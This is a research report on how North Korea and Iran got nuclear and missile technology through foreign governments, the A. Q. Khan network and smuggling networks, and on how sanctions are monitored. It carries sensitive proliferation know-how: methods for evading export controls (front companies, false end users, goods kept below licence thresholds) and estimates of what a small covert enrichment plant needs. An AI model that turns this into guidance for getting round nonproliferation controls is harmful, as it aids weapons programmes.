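North Korean scientists began training in 1956 at Dubna, an international nuclear institute near Moscow. Soviet specialists then helped choose the site at Yongbyon and supplied the research reactor and a radiochemical laboratory, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Exports* (Pollack, 2010). The Soviet government tried to keep the work civilian. From the late 1960s to the 1980s, North Korea asked the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary for more help, mostly without success.

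The Soviet Union therefore did not give North Korea the reactor that made its plutonium. The reactor is cooled by gas and uses graphite to slow the neutrons, a type that only Britain and France had built before. Pollack notes that it closely resembles a power station that a British company built at Tokai, Japan, in the early 1960s. It runs on natural uranium, which North Korea mines, so it needs no enriched fuel from abroad. North Korea also built its own fuel and reprocessing plants, apparently with technology that it bought or stole from companies in richer countries.

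Having no open partner also helped North Korea hide its nuclear program. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) recounts how slowly American intelligence came to understand the reactor. Analysts first spotted it in 1982, two years into construction, and realised only in 1984 that it was suited to producing plutonium. They became convinced in 1989 that North Korea wanted weapons. By the time other governments took joint action in 1992, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

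In return for its help, Moscow pressed North Korea to join the NPT, and North Korea joined in 1985. Moscow had also offered it power reactors for joining, but never built them.

### Egyptian Scuds and the argument over Soviet engineers

North Korea's missile programme started with a few Soviet-made Scuds that Egypt handed over in the late 1970s or around 1980. North Korean pilots had flown for Egypt in its 1973 war with Israel. By the usual account, engineers took the Scuds apart, copied them and flew the first copies in 1984. Within a few years North Korea was a leading exporter of ballistic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2006). Pollack says China, and possibly Soviet experts, also helped early on.

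Two German rocket engineers, Robert Schmucker and Markus Schiller, doubt that copying alone explains North Korea's missile progress. The country put its Scud copies and the larger Nodong into service after far fewer test flights than other countries needed for similar missiles. Schmucker and Schiller suspect that it received Soviet parts, complete missiles and engineers. In 1992 Russian officials stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea, and outsiders don't know how many others got through. But North Korea may also have run few tests because it accepted unreliable missiles or learned from its customers' flights.

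In 2017 North Korea flew the Hwasong-12 and its first ICBMs with a powerful new engine, which revived the argument over foreign help. Michael Elleman, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, matched the engine to the Soviet RD-250 family and thought smugglers had probably obtained engines from Ukraine or Russia. Ukraine denied any involvement, and American intelligence officials said North Korea could make such engines itself. Either way, the design is probably Soviet. Nobody has shown that the Russian or Ukrainian government approved a transfer, so any foreign help more likely came from individuals or smugglers than from a government.

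### Russia since 2022

Russia's help since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine is different because the government itself is the supplier. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and eleven governments set up a team to replace the panel. The team reported in May 2025 that North Korea had sent Russia as many as nine million artillery shells and rockets in 2024 and at least 100 ballistic missiles in all. More than 14,000 North Korean troops had also gone to Russia by then.

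In return, the team found, Russia had supplied:

- at least one Pantsir air-defence vehicle, along with jamming equipment
- over a million barrels of refined oil between March and October 2024, when the UN limit was 500,000 a year
- data on how North Korean missiles performed in combat, which led to better guidance.

The combat data may matter most for North Korea's nuclear force, since the country could put nuclear warheads on short-range missiles of the same kind. It had never before seen dozens of its missiles fly against working air defences.

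Other reports of Russian help are less well supported. Vladimir Putin offered help with satellites in September 2023, and North Korea put one into orbit two months later, but it had been preparing that launch for some time. In September 2025, South Korean newspapers reported that Russia had delivered reactor parts from old submarines, and the South Korean government said it was checking the claim. The monitoring team did not report any transfer of warhead designs or fissile material.

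Russia has reasons both to share such secrets and to keep them. In a companion study of suppliers, Kroenig found that governments are more likely to give sensitive assistance when the recipient shares their enemy and when they are less vulnerable to pressure from a superpower. Russia now meets both conditions. He also found that governments are less likely to help much weaker states, because they could no longer push those states around once they had a bomb. That may be why Moscow held back in the 1960s, and it could still hold back for the same reason.

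### Iran's American, Chinese and Russian suppliers

Iran's revolutionary government benefited from a research reactor that the United States had given the Shah. According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Iranian scientists irradiated uranium in the reactor between 1988 and 1992 and secretly separated plutonium from it. They obtained only milligrams. The reactor was more useful as a justification for enriching uranium to almost 20 percent. It runs on fuel enriched to that level, and in 2010 Iran said it was enriching uranium to meet that need.

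China supplied material more directly useful for a weapons programme. In 1991 it sold Iran about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium, including a tonne already in the gas form that centrifuges need. Iran did not declare the purchase to the IAEA until 2003, and by then it had secretly used a little of the gas to test centrifuges. China also agreed to build a plant at Isfahan to turn uranium ore concentrate into that gas. China pulled out in 1997 under American pressure, but Iran kept the drawings and finished the plant itself.

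Russia took over the unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in 1995. German builders had started it in 1975 and left after the revolution, and Iraq had bombed it during the Iran-Iraq War. The Russian nuclear ministry also discussed selling Iran a centrifuge plant, but President Boris Yeltsin dropped the plan in May 1995 after President Bill Clinton objected. Bushehr began supplying electricity in 2011. It has added little to Iran's ability to make a bomb, because Russia supplies the fuel and takes back the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. The arrangement also weakens Iran's case for a large enrichment industry, since its only working power reactor has not needed Iranian fuel.

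The most worrying Russian help may have come from Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at a Soviet weapons laboratory. In 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert had assisted Iran's work on setting off high explosives. The expert had spent much of his career in his own country's weapons programme and was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. News reports identified him as Danilenko, who said he was there to make tiny industrial diamonds, which does require carefully controlled explosions. Even if that is true, his work may have given Iran knowledge useful for an implosion bomb. There is no public evidence that the Russian government sent him.

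### Sanctioned states as suppliers

North Korea began supplying Iran during its war with Iraq, when few governments would sell Iran weapons. North Korea sent about 100 Scud missiles in 1987 and 1988, and Iran fired most of them at Iraqi cities. The Congressional Research Service also stresses that Iran received help in producing its own Scuds.

The next missile was the Nodong, essentially an enlarged Scud with a range of about 1,300 kilometres, enough to reach Israel from western Iran. North Korea tested it in 1993 and sold it to Iran soon afterwards. Iran flew its version, the Shahab-3, in July 1998, three months after Pakistan flew its own, which it had obtained partly in exchange for centrifuges. Russian firms and institutes also contributed to the Shahab-3, and the United States imposed sanctions on several of them. Iranian engineers later gave the missile a lighter body and a better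 warhead section, and Iran fired these improved versions at Israel in 2024. By 2008 Iran was also testing a two-stage, solid-fuelled missile, years before North Korea had anything similar.

North Korea helped Syria build a nuclear reactor. American intelligence officials date the cooperation to 1997, and construction began in 2001 in a remote valley near the Euphrates. *North Korean WMD Trading Relationships* (Vaicikonis, 2011) describes how North Korea provided designs, advice and parts, and how the builders added a false roof and walls to hide the reactor's shape from satellites. Israel learned of the reactor in late 2006 and bombed it in September 2007. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was.

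Pollack suggests that the 1994 deal with the United States made the project possible, because it stopped work on North Korea's own reactors and freed experienced builders to work elsewhere. He cannot explain how Syria paid. Some reports claim that Iran financed the reactor, and he raises the possibility that Syria was to share the plutonium with North Korea. Syria would also have needed a reprocessing plant, and Kroenig found no firm evidence that North Korea had supplied one. Although both governments were closely watched, they worked together for about nine years before anyone found the reactor. Pollack attributes the discovery largely to luck.

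He also expected North Korea to trade uranium for Iran's experience with centrifuges, which he thought the North Koreans had not yet mastered. He wrote this in October 2010, and a month later North Korea showed American visitors a finished centrifuge hall. It evidently needed Iran less than he supposed. There is still much less evidence of nuclear cooperation between the two countries than of missile sales.

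### What the statistics can show

Kroenig used data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to test whether sensitive assistance makes a country more likely to acquire the bomb. Twelve countries received such assistance and nine acquired the bomb, but only China, Israel and Pakistan did both. He used a hazard model, which estimates how much a factor changes the chance that a country without the bomb gets it in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivals, allies and other factors, he found that sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 percent, to about eight times what it would otherwise be. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 percent.

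The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 28 times, based on the published standard error. Kroenig reports in a footnote that the result remains statistically significant if China, Israel or Pakistan alone is removed, but not if any two of them are. This is because only three of the twelve recipients got the bomb (25 percent), compared with six of the other 144 countries (4 percent). Removing two of those three lowers the recipients' share to one in ten.

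*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that even training and reactors make a country more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if it faces a security threat. In Kroenig's data, however, countries that had foreign help building a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

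Miller found that nuclear power programmes had no significant effect on whether countries started or finished a weapons programme. Twenty-eight countries built or inherited power reactors and never pursued a bomb. He argues that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but also attracts inspectors and spies and exposes the country to sanctions that could cut off its foreign fuel and equipment.

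These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including many for training and research, whereas Miller counts only power reactors, so his measure excludes the Soviet help to North Korea. Both could be right if training gives a state useful skills while a large power industry gives it reasons not to seek a bomb. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign civilian agreements. Kroenig tried to reduce this problem by comparing recipients with similar countries that got no help, and the estimated effect grew. But no such comparison can match countries on how badly their leaders wanted a bomb.

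Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that help can even slow a programme down. In his view, the governments that seek help are often the least able to use it, because they lack the industry, skilled people and sound management that the technology requires. He cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to get a centrifuge working from stolen European plans, while countries that designed simpler machines themselves took two years on average. This is some evidence for his view, but the comparison is not very fair, because several of those countries were more industrialised than Pakistan.

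These statistics describe North Korea and Iran poorly. Kroenig's data end in 2000, so both appear as recipients that failed to get a bomb. Extending the data to 2006 would count North Korea as a success for sensitive assistance, although, as Montgomery notes, its first test used plutonium and did not depend on Pakistani centrifuges. Iran would still count as a failure, even though it stopped short by choice. With so few cases, the statistics can rule out only the simplest claims, such as that sensitive assistance is necessary or that it is enough. Six countries built the bomb without it, and most recipients never built one.

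### What neither state could have done alone

The history is a better guide to individual steps than the averages are. The last column of the table below is a judgement, and "later" could mean anything from a few years to decades.

| Step | Help from governments | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's first nuclear specialists | Soviet training and research reactor | Later |
| North Korea's plutonium | None known for the main reactor | Much the same, once it had specialists |
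| North Korea's first ballistic missiles | Egyptian Scuds, perhaps Chinese and Soviet advice | Much later |
| Iran's uranium gas | Chinese uranium and plant drawings | A few years later |
| Iran's first medium-range missile | North Korean Nodong, some Russian help | Much later |
| Iran's power reactor | German and Russian construction | Probably never, but no bomb depended on it |

The argument that foreign help was indispensable is strongest for missiles. Neither country had a rocket industry to build on, and a working Scud gave engineers an engine, a guidance system and proven dimensions. The argument is weaker for fissile material. North Korea made its plutonium without a patron, and Miller cites research by the physicist Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest skills can develop simple centrifuges by itself.

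Much of the help also cannot be taken back. North Korea now makes its own centrifuges, and in June 2026 it announced a plan to raise its capacity to make ballistic and cruise missiles 2.5-fold in five years, Van Diepen reports. It has yet to demonstrate more difficult technologies, such as a warhead that survives re-entry at ICBM speed or a reactor that can power a submarine, both of which Russia mastered decades ago.

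## Buying through smugglers and front companies

No government has admitted giving Iran or North Korea a centrifuge. Both countries got designs and sample machines from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who ran a smuggling network while in charge of a state laboratory. They also bought materials, instruments and machine tools from ordinary manufacturers, many of which did not know who the real customer was. These purchases were crucial to both nuclear programmes, according to *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California.

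### How Khan went from buyer to seller

In May 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. His employers let him visit its plant at Almelo without clearance. India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. Late that year, while translating papers on two German centrifuge designs, he had them to himself for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005).

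The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the blueprints. Pakistani diplomats in Europe had already begun approaching Urenco's suppliers for parts, and Khan knew which firms made which parts. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978.

Dutch officials had been watching Khan since the early 1970s, but American intelligence officers twice persuaded them not to arrest him because the Americans wanted to see what he did next. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons.

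Around that time Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. His laboratory was also replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with the P-2, which spins about twice as fast, so he had old machines to sell. Laufer writes that Western agencies thought he was still buying only for Pakistan and missed the start of his export business.

### What Iran and North Korea received

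Some of the details about North Korea below come from *Shopping For Mass Destruction* (Salisbury, 2024), a study of the country's purchasing, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank.

| | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About 1987 to 1995 | About 1997 to 2001, or possibly 2003 |
| Goods | Drawings and more than 2,000 parts and sub-assemblies, first for P-1 and later for P-2 machines | About two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, drawings, measuring equipment and access to Khan's workshops |
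| Payment | About $3 million for the P-2 parts; the price of the rest is uncertain | Disputed: missile technology, cash or both |
| Main evidence | Iran's disclosures to the IAEA and the police testimony of Khan's deputy | Statements by Pakistani officials and by Khan |

The $3 million figure comes from B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman and Khan's chief lieutenant, whom Malaysian police questioned. His account contradicts the Pakistani government's claim that nothing went to Iran after 1991. Iran later showed IAEA inspectors a handwritten offer from 1987 that included equipment for casting uranium metal, a step needed to make a bomb. Iranian officials said they had never asked for that equipment.

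The evidence on North Korea is weaker. The figure of two dozen centrifuges comes from the 2006 memoir of Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, who had an obvious interest in presenting Khan as a lone criminal.

It is still disputed whether Pakistan paid for North Korean missiles with centrifuges. The two countries began working together on missiles in 1992, and Khan's laboratory developed Pakistan's Ghauri missile from North Korea's Nodong. Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times. Pakistan ran short of foreign currency in 1996, which would have made barter attractive. In the summer of 2001, American satellites spotted a Pakistani cargo plane being loaded with missile parts near Pyongyang. All this is consistent with a trade of centrifuges for missiles, but Pakistan's leaders say it paid in cash, and the evidence would look much the same if it had. In 2003, the US State Department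 sanctioned Khan's laboratory over missile deals but said it lacked the evidence to sanction it over nuclear ones.

Khan said that Pakistan's army chief, Jehangir Karamat, had known of the exchange. He also released a letter, dated 1998 and apparently from a senior North Korean official, reporting that Karamat had received $3 million. Karamat denies everything and calls the letter a forgery.

Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and took sole responsibility, but military staff had travelled with him to North Korea, and exports under the defence ministry were exempt from the usual checks. In 1999 the government had published an advertisement explaining how to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Musharraf pardoned Khan almost immediately after the confession and never let foreign investigators question him. Some senior officers very probably knew about the dealings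 with North Korea. Nobody outside Pakistan has shown whether the government ordered those dealings, and the evidence for state involvement in the sales to Iran is weaker.

### The seizure of the *BBC China*

Khan's largest customer was Libya, which ordered a complete plant of 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, which together had about a million parts. Tahir gave a Malaysian factory a $13 million contract for some of the parts, and the factory's representatives later said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The CIA believed that Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but when its officers mentioned this figure, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023).

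On 4 October 2003 the German cargo ship *BBC China*, carrying goods from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, which held parts for about 1,000 centrifuges. The officials knew which containers to ask for because Western agencies had informants inside the network. The agencies reportedly also used this access to slip sabotaged equipment into other shipments.

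Even so, they missed a container full of P-2 parts, which reached Libya on the same ship in March 2004. By then Libya had given up its nuclear programme, with much of the equipment still in its crates, and the Libyans themselves reported the container. The factory had also sent three earlier shipments that nobody stopped.

Analysts still argue about how much Khan's sales mattered. Many of the centrifuges were second-hand, and some were so bad that he had to send replacements. But Iran later developed at least ten centrifuge models, and it would probably have started years later without the drawings and samples.

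### How the buying works now

Since Khan's arrest, both governments have relied mainly on their own buyers, whose main obstacle is export licensing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of 48 governments, agrees on lists of goods that exporters may sell abroad only with a licence, and another group does the same for missile technology. The lists cover weapons-specific equipment and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Many dual-use goods are covered only if they meet a technical threshold, such as a minimum strength or accuracy.

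Buyers therefore often look for products just below the threshold. These attract less scrutiny and may work well enough, though they are more likely to fail. Selling them to a weapons programme is still illegal under the UN resolutions on North Korea, which cover anything that could contribute to such a programme. But officials can apply that rule only if they know where the goods are going.

In the usual chain, as CNS (2014) describes it, a state trading company at home passes a request to a trusted agent abroad, who uses local middlemen and front companies to approach a manufacturer or distributor. Someone in the chain names a false end user with a harmless purpose. For example, in 2011 North Korea bought six enormous Chinese trucks, supposedly for the lumber industry, and in 2012 it paraded them in Pyongyang carrying ICBMs. Goods often travel under a vague description through a third country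 with weak controls, much as smuggled AI chips do. Many of the firms involved are honest, and each may know only the next firm in the chain.

Many countries had weak controls. In early 2011 only about 60 percent of UN members had laws restricting nuclear and dual-use exports, and only a quarter had financial controls aimed at weapons programmes.

Payment is harder to arrange because banks screen for sanctioned customers. Iran and North Korea have responded by paying through layers of front companies and in cash. North Korea also used a simpler method. Chinese traders in the border city of Dandong sold its coal in China and spent the proceeds on goods for North Korea, from sugar to dual-use metals, so the money did not need to enter the country. According to an American court filing, one of these trading firms imported nearly $700 million of coal between 2013 and 2017. The United States sought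 to confiscate $4.08 million from the firm's network, about 0.6 percent of the coal's value.

Front companies are also easy to replace. An unnamed government told the UN that North Korea reorganises its trading bodies every eight months. 38 North's *Smoke and Mirrors* (2014) found from marketing material that the North Korean machine-tool maker Ryonha, after coming under sanctions, sold its products as "Millim Technology Company" in China and "Koryo Technologies" in Russia. Sanctions lists lag behind, and fewer than 5 percent of the people and organisations in the UN experts' reports on North Korea are under UN sanctions, according to RUSI's *UN Sanctions*.

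### An Iranian order for American pressure gauges

Operators of a centrifuge plant need to know the gas pressure in their machines, because a sudden change can mean one is about to fail. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, makes suitable gauges, called pressure transducers. American law forbids exporting them to Iran and requires a licence to export them to China.

In 2009 an Iranian buyer, Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, asked a Chinese businessman, Sihai Cheng, whether he could get gauges. Cheng had been supplying Iranian customers for years, according to The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016). He bought the gauges for dummy companies in China and sent them to Tehran. He also sold Jamili valves, titanium and electronic switches, and used the threat of war between Iran and the United States to increase his profits.

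Official accounts differ on how many gauges he supplied. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods* gives 1,185 between 2009 and 2011. *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*, from ICE, whose customs investigators worked on the case, gives nearly 2,000.

The indictment named Eyvaz Technic, a maker of vacuum equipment, as the end user, according to Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*. But at sentencing, prosecutors named Kalaye Electric, which ran Iran's centrifuge work. Both are probably right, since the European Union's sanctions listing for Eyvaz says it supplied pressure transducers to Kalaye.

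Iran Times (2014) reported that prosecutors also pointed to photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad at Natanz in which MKS gauges are visible on the centrifuges. The best-known such photographs date from April 2008, a year before Cheng's first shipments. If prosecutors meant those, Iran already had another source for the gauges. In a separate case, a sales manager at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary pleaded guilty to using false end users to get export licences for the same type of gauge. The prosecutors did not accuse MKS itself of anything.

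British police arrested Cheng, the middleman, in February 2014, about five years after his first delivery. In January 2016 an American judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, then the longest American sentence for export violations. Jamili, the buyer, never stood trial. Export Practitioner's *Chinese National Sent to Prison for Iran Exports* (2016) reported that American prosecutors dropped the charges against him that same month as part of a prisoner exchange.

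The judge found that Cheng had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon". The gauges certainly supported enrichment, but Iran was enriching at Natanz under IAEA inspection. NTI's *Act Now to Deter the Next Nuclear Smuggling State* points out that inspectors treated the plant as peaceful even while illegally bought parts helped it expand, and that no treaty forbids states from smuggling such goods.

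The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran a legal way to buy dual-use goods if the UN approved each purchase. This channel received only 37 requests in its early years, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel Part 2*, and UN officials reported several shipments that had bypassed it. Iran still buys through smugglers. Iran Watch's *Our Publications* reports that in December 2024 American prosecutors charged two men with sending American electronics through Switzerland to a supplier of the Revolutionary Guards.

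### A North Korean diplomat in Moscow

O Yong Ho was a commercial counsellor at North Korea's embassy in Moscow. Officially he bought civilian and consumer goods. According to information that a UN member state gave the UN's experts, he was also a buyer for the academy that develops North Korea's missiles. Salisbury sets out what he allegedly tried to get between 2016 and 2020:

- 3,000 tons of submarine steel, worth more than $10 million, which he took a North Korean delegation to inspect and planned to send home by rail
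- steel for liquid-fuelled missiles and presses for making the nose tips of re-entry vehicles
- aramid fibre, better known as Kevlar, and the equipment to make it.

He apparently had more success getting technical information than heavy goods. A Russian contact gave him handwritten instructions for using a catalyst in solid rocket fuel, and a rocket scientist gave him computer drawings connected with a Soviet cruise missile. Nobody has shown that the steel left Russia.

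Cheng had to hide his customer from an American manufacturer, but O, an accredited diplomat, dealt directly with people in a country that had voted for the sanctions he was breaking, apparently for four years. Another Russian businessman, who sold bearings to North Korea, said he had dealt with one diplomat at the embassy for several years and then with his successor. Such purchases depend much less on deception than on the host government's willingness to ignore them.

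The case against O rests on information from one government, which the UN's experts did not name. O never went on trial, so no court has tested that information.

### The goods that were hardest to replace

UN experts and governments have published long lists of goods that North Korea might need from abroad. The seven types below appear most often, and Iran has sought most of them too.

| Goods | Use | Why they are hard to make at home |
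|---|---|---|
| Special steels and high-grade carbon fibre | Centrifuge rotors, missile bodies | Quality must be uniform, because a small flaw can break a part under stress |
| Precision machine tools | Shaping metal parts | They need precise bearings and controllers of their own |
| Vacuum pumps, valves and pressure gauges | Running centrifuge plants | They must withstand corrosive uranium gas for years |
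| Frequency inverters | Keeping centrifuge motors at a steady speed | They need reliable power electronics |
| Aluminium powder and other fuel ingredients | Solid-fuelled missiles | Purity and particle size must be consistent |
| Guidance sensors and microchips | Steering missiles | Only specialised factories make good ones |
| Very large truck chassis | Carrying and launching missiles | Few factories build them, and they are expensive |

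North Korea could make some of these goods, but not in the quantity or quality it wanted. One government told UN experts in 2020 that North Korea's plant for solid-fuel chemicals "might not be operating well". The amounts North Korea needed were often small. UN experts estimated that its missile programme used around 10 tons of aluminium powder a year, which would fit on one lorry.

Specialists whom Salisbury interviewed disliked the common term "chokepoints" for these goods. Chinese factories can now supply most or all of the dual-use goods that North Korea needs, and one specialist said that Western goods "are not make or break" for its missiles. North Korea bought pressure gauges for its centrifuges from a Chinese company in 2013 and 2016. The goods that North Korea has to import also change over time. It had struggled to build its largest missile trucks, but by 2024 the UN's experts thought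 it was becoming self-sufficient in them. Their report also listed 60 critical items for the missile programme, and North Korean agents had tried to buy 23 of them abroad since 2018.

These were bottlenecks in that getting them took both programmes time and money, but there is little sign that lacking any one of them ever stopped either programme for good.

### How purchases come to light

Some purchases fail because a manufacturer or licensing officer becomes suspicious, and others because intelligence agencies discover them. In the mid-1980s American officials noticed North Korean orders in West Germany for remote-handling equipment and shielded cells, which suggested a hidden reprocessing plant. In April 2003 German authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal that was taking North Korea aluminium tubes of the right size for P-2 centrifuges. A National Security Agency document in The Intercept's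 *Snowden Archive* describes how officials used intelligence about a shipment of missile electronics for Iran to have it removed from an aircraft just before take-off.

Nobody knows what share of purchases such efforts stop. American officials have said that the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which about 100 countries cooperate to stop weapons cargoes, blocked at least 30 transfers. That figure covers several countries' programmes and doesn't show how many other transfers got through. CNS estimated in 2014 that the United States might have 75 or more investigations of nuclear smuggling open at any time, and the European Union hundreds. More investigations could mean more smuggling or better police work. The UN Panel of Experts (2015) received no reports of new seizures of goods going to or from North Korea, yet found widespread evidence that the country was evading sanctions.

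Almost everything known about these networks comes from people who were caught, and they may not be typical, because careless buyers are more likely to be caught than careful ones. American prosecutors also build cases around American goods, so those goods may look more important than they are. A sale by a Chinese factory to a Chinese front company leaves almost no public trace, and detailed records of China's exports to North Korea have been unavailable since 2017. *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, 2025) maps North Korea's evasion network using 12 years of UN reports and other material. The map can help investigators choose targets among known companies, but it cannot show how many other companies are involved.

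Missile wreckage partly avoids this problem because it contains parts from purchases that succeeded. In early 2024 a British group, Conflict Armament Research, examined a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at Ukraine and found 290 foreign electronic components. More than three-quarters came from American companies. More than three-quarters of the parts it could date were made between 2021 and 2023, so some went from factory to battlefield within about a year. According to later press reports, some of the apparently European and Japanese parts were counterfeits. There is no comparable evidence for centrifuges, because they stay inside enrichment plants.

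### Who monitors North Korea now

A UN panel of experts, set up in 2009, provided much of the public evidence on North Korean buying for 15 years and published more than 20 reports. It closed on 30 April 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal. The sanctions remain in force and a Security Council committee still oversees them, but the committee had no chair in August 2026 because Council members could not agree on one, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

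Eleven governments set up a replacement monitoring team in October 2024: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and five European states. China and Russia, where most North Korean buyers work, do not take part. Some Security Council members doubt that the team has the authority of a UN body. It relies on information from its members and on open sources. It warned 35 countries in advance of its latest report and gave them a chance to respond.

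The group, called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, published that report in September 2026 under the title *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*. It estimates that North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad and earned $450 million to $800 million from them in 2025. ICAN's rough estimate of North Korea's entire nuclear spending that year falls within that range of earnings. Some people handle both workers and weapons parts. Choe Chol Min, a Beijing-based buyer for North Korea's missile program whom the United States sanctioned in 2023, had also helped send more than a thousand workers to China.

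Hou (2026) reported in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea dismissed the team as a "ghost group". In late October the eleven governments and the European Union promised in a joint statement to keep enforcing the sanctions. North Korea called the statement a "strategic failure" and said that pressure would not change its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

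A human rights group in Seoul reported in June that North Korea's banned exports of coal and minerals had rebounded, with ships moving them through China and Russia (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)). The monitoring team's three reports so far have covered military cooperation with Russia, computer crime and labour. None has focused on what North Korea buys for its missiles and centrifuges, so the detailed public record of those purchases largely ends in 2024.

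## Turning imported parts and designs into working weapons technology

Libya, Iran and North Korea all obtained the same two Pakistani centrifuge designs, the P-1 and the P-2. Libya never enriched uranium. Iran took 19 years to get its first full cascade running. North Korea had a hall of about 2,000 machines by 2010. Their results differed much more than their purchases did, so the explanation must lie largely in what each country's engineers and managers did with the goods.

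### What drawings leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and have not fully written down. Most people can ride a bicycle, but nobody learns to ride from a manual. Drawings and computer files can be copied exactly, whereas tacit knowledge usually passes between people who work side by side, and it fades when nobody practises it. (Whether the weights of an AI model carry such skill with them is a separate question.)

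The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that bomb-making depends on this kind of skill. If design work stopped for long enough, they wrote, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become "uninvented". A later generation would still have the documents but would have to work out much of the rest again.

Part of their evidence comes from the first bomb project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to run the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the argument, describes the practical work the physicists had underestimated. For example, workers had to learn to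 mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and the laboratory used more than 20,000 castings in 18 months of test implosions.

Copying a proven bomb design was also hard. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still needed four years to build their version, slightly longer than the original project had taken. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos needed five years. They never learned to cast the explosive blocks to exactly the right shape and filled the gaps with PVC tape. American officials said Pakistan got a proven bomb design from China and then spent several years mastering it.

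MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty people from American weapons laboratories. One said that a new designer needed five years to become useful, and another had tried to write a classified textbook of bomb design and given up. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing at the time, so they had a reason to stress experience that only tests provide. But the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the value of written knowledge, did not contradict the designers.

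A later American case supports the argument better than the interviews do. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret warhead material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that few records of the process survived and that almost all the experienced staff had left. Los Alamos later explained that the original material had needed an impurity to work. The first makers had not known this, so they could not have recorded it.

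Still, the need for tacit knowledge has delayed bomb programmes more than it has stopped them. According to MacKenzie, the first tests of all the later nuclear powers up to the 1990s seem to have worked. North Korea's weak first test was an exception, but its second went better. Some of the skill can come from nuclear power stations or the design of anti-tank weapons, and knowing that a bomb is possible saves a lot of wasted effort.

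### How hard it is to build a simple centrifuge

Scott Kemp, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) physicist whose research Miller cites, gives much less weight to technical barriers. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he argued that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that more than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently and that most of them never built a bomb.

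The plant he has in mind is small. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, a blog post that draws on Kemp's article, estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year in a space the size of a school cafeteria, for perhaps $20 million. American officials worried about such plants around 1960. A contractor's report from the time concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult to build", according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

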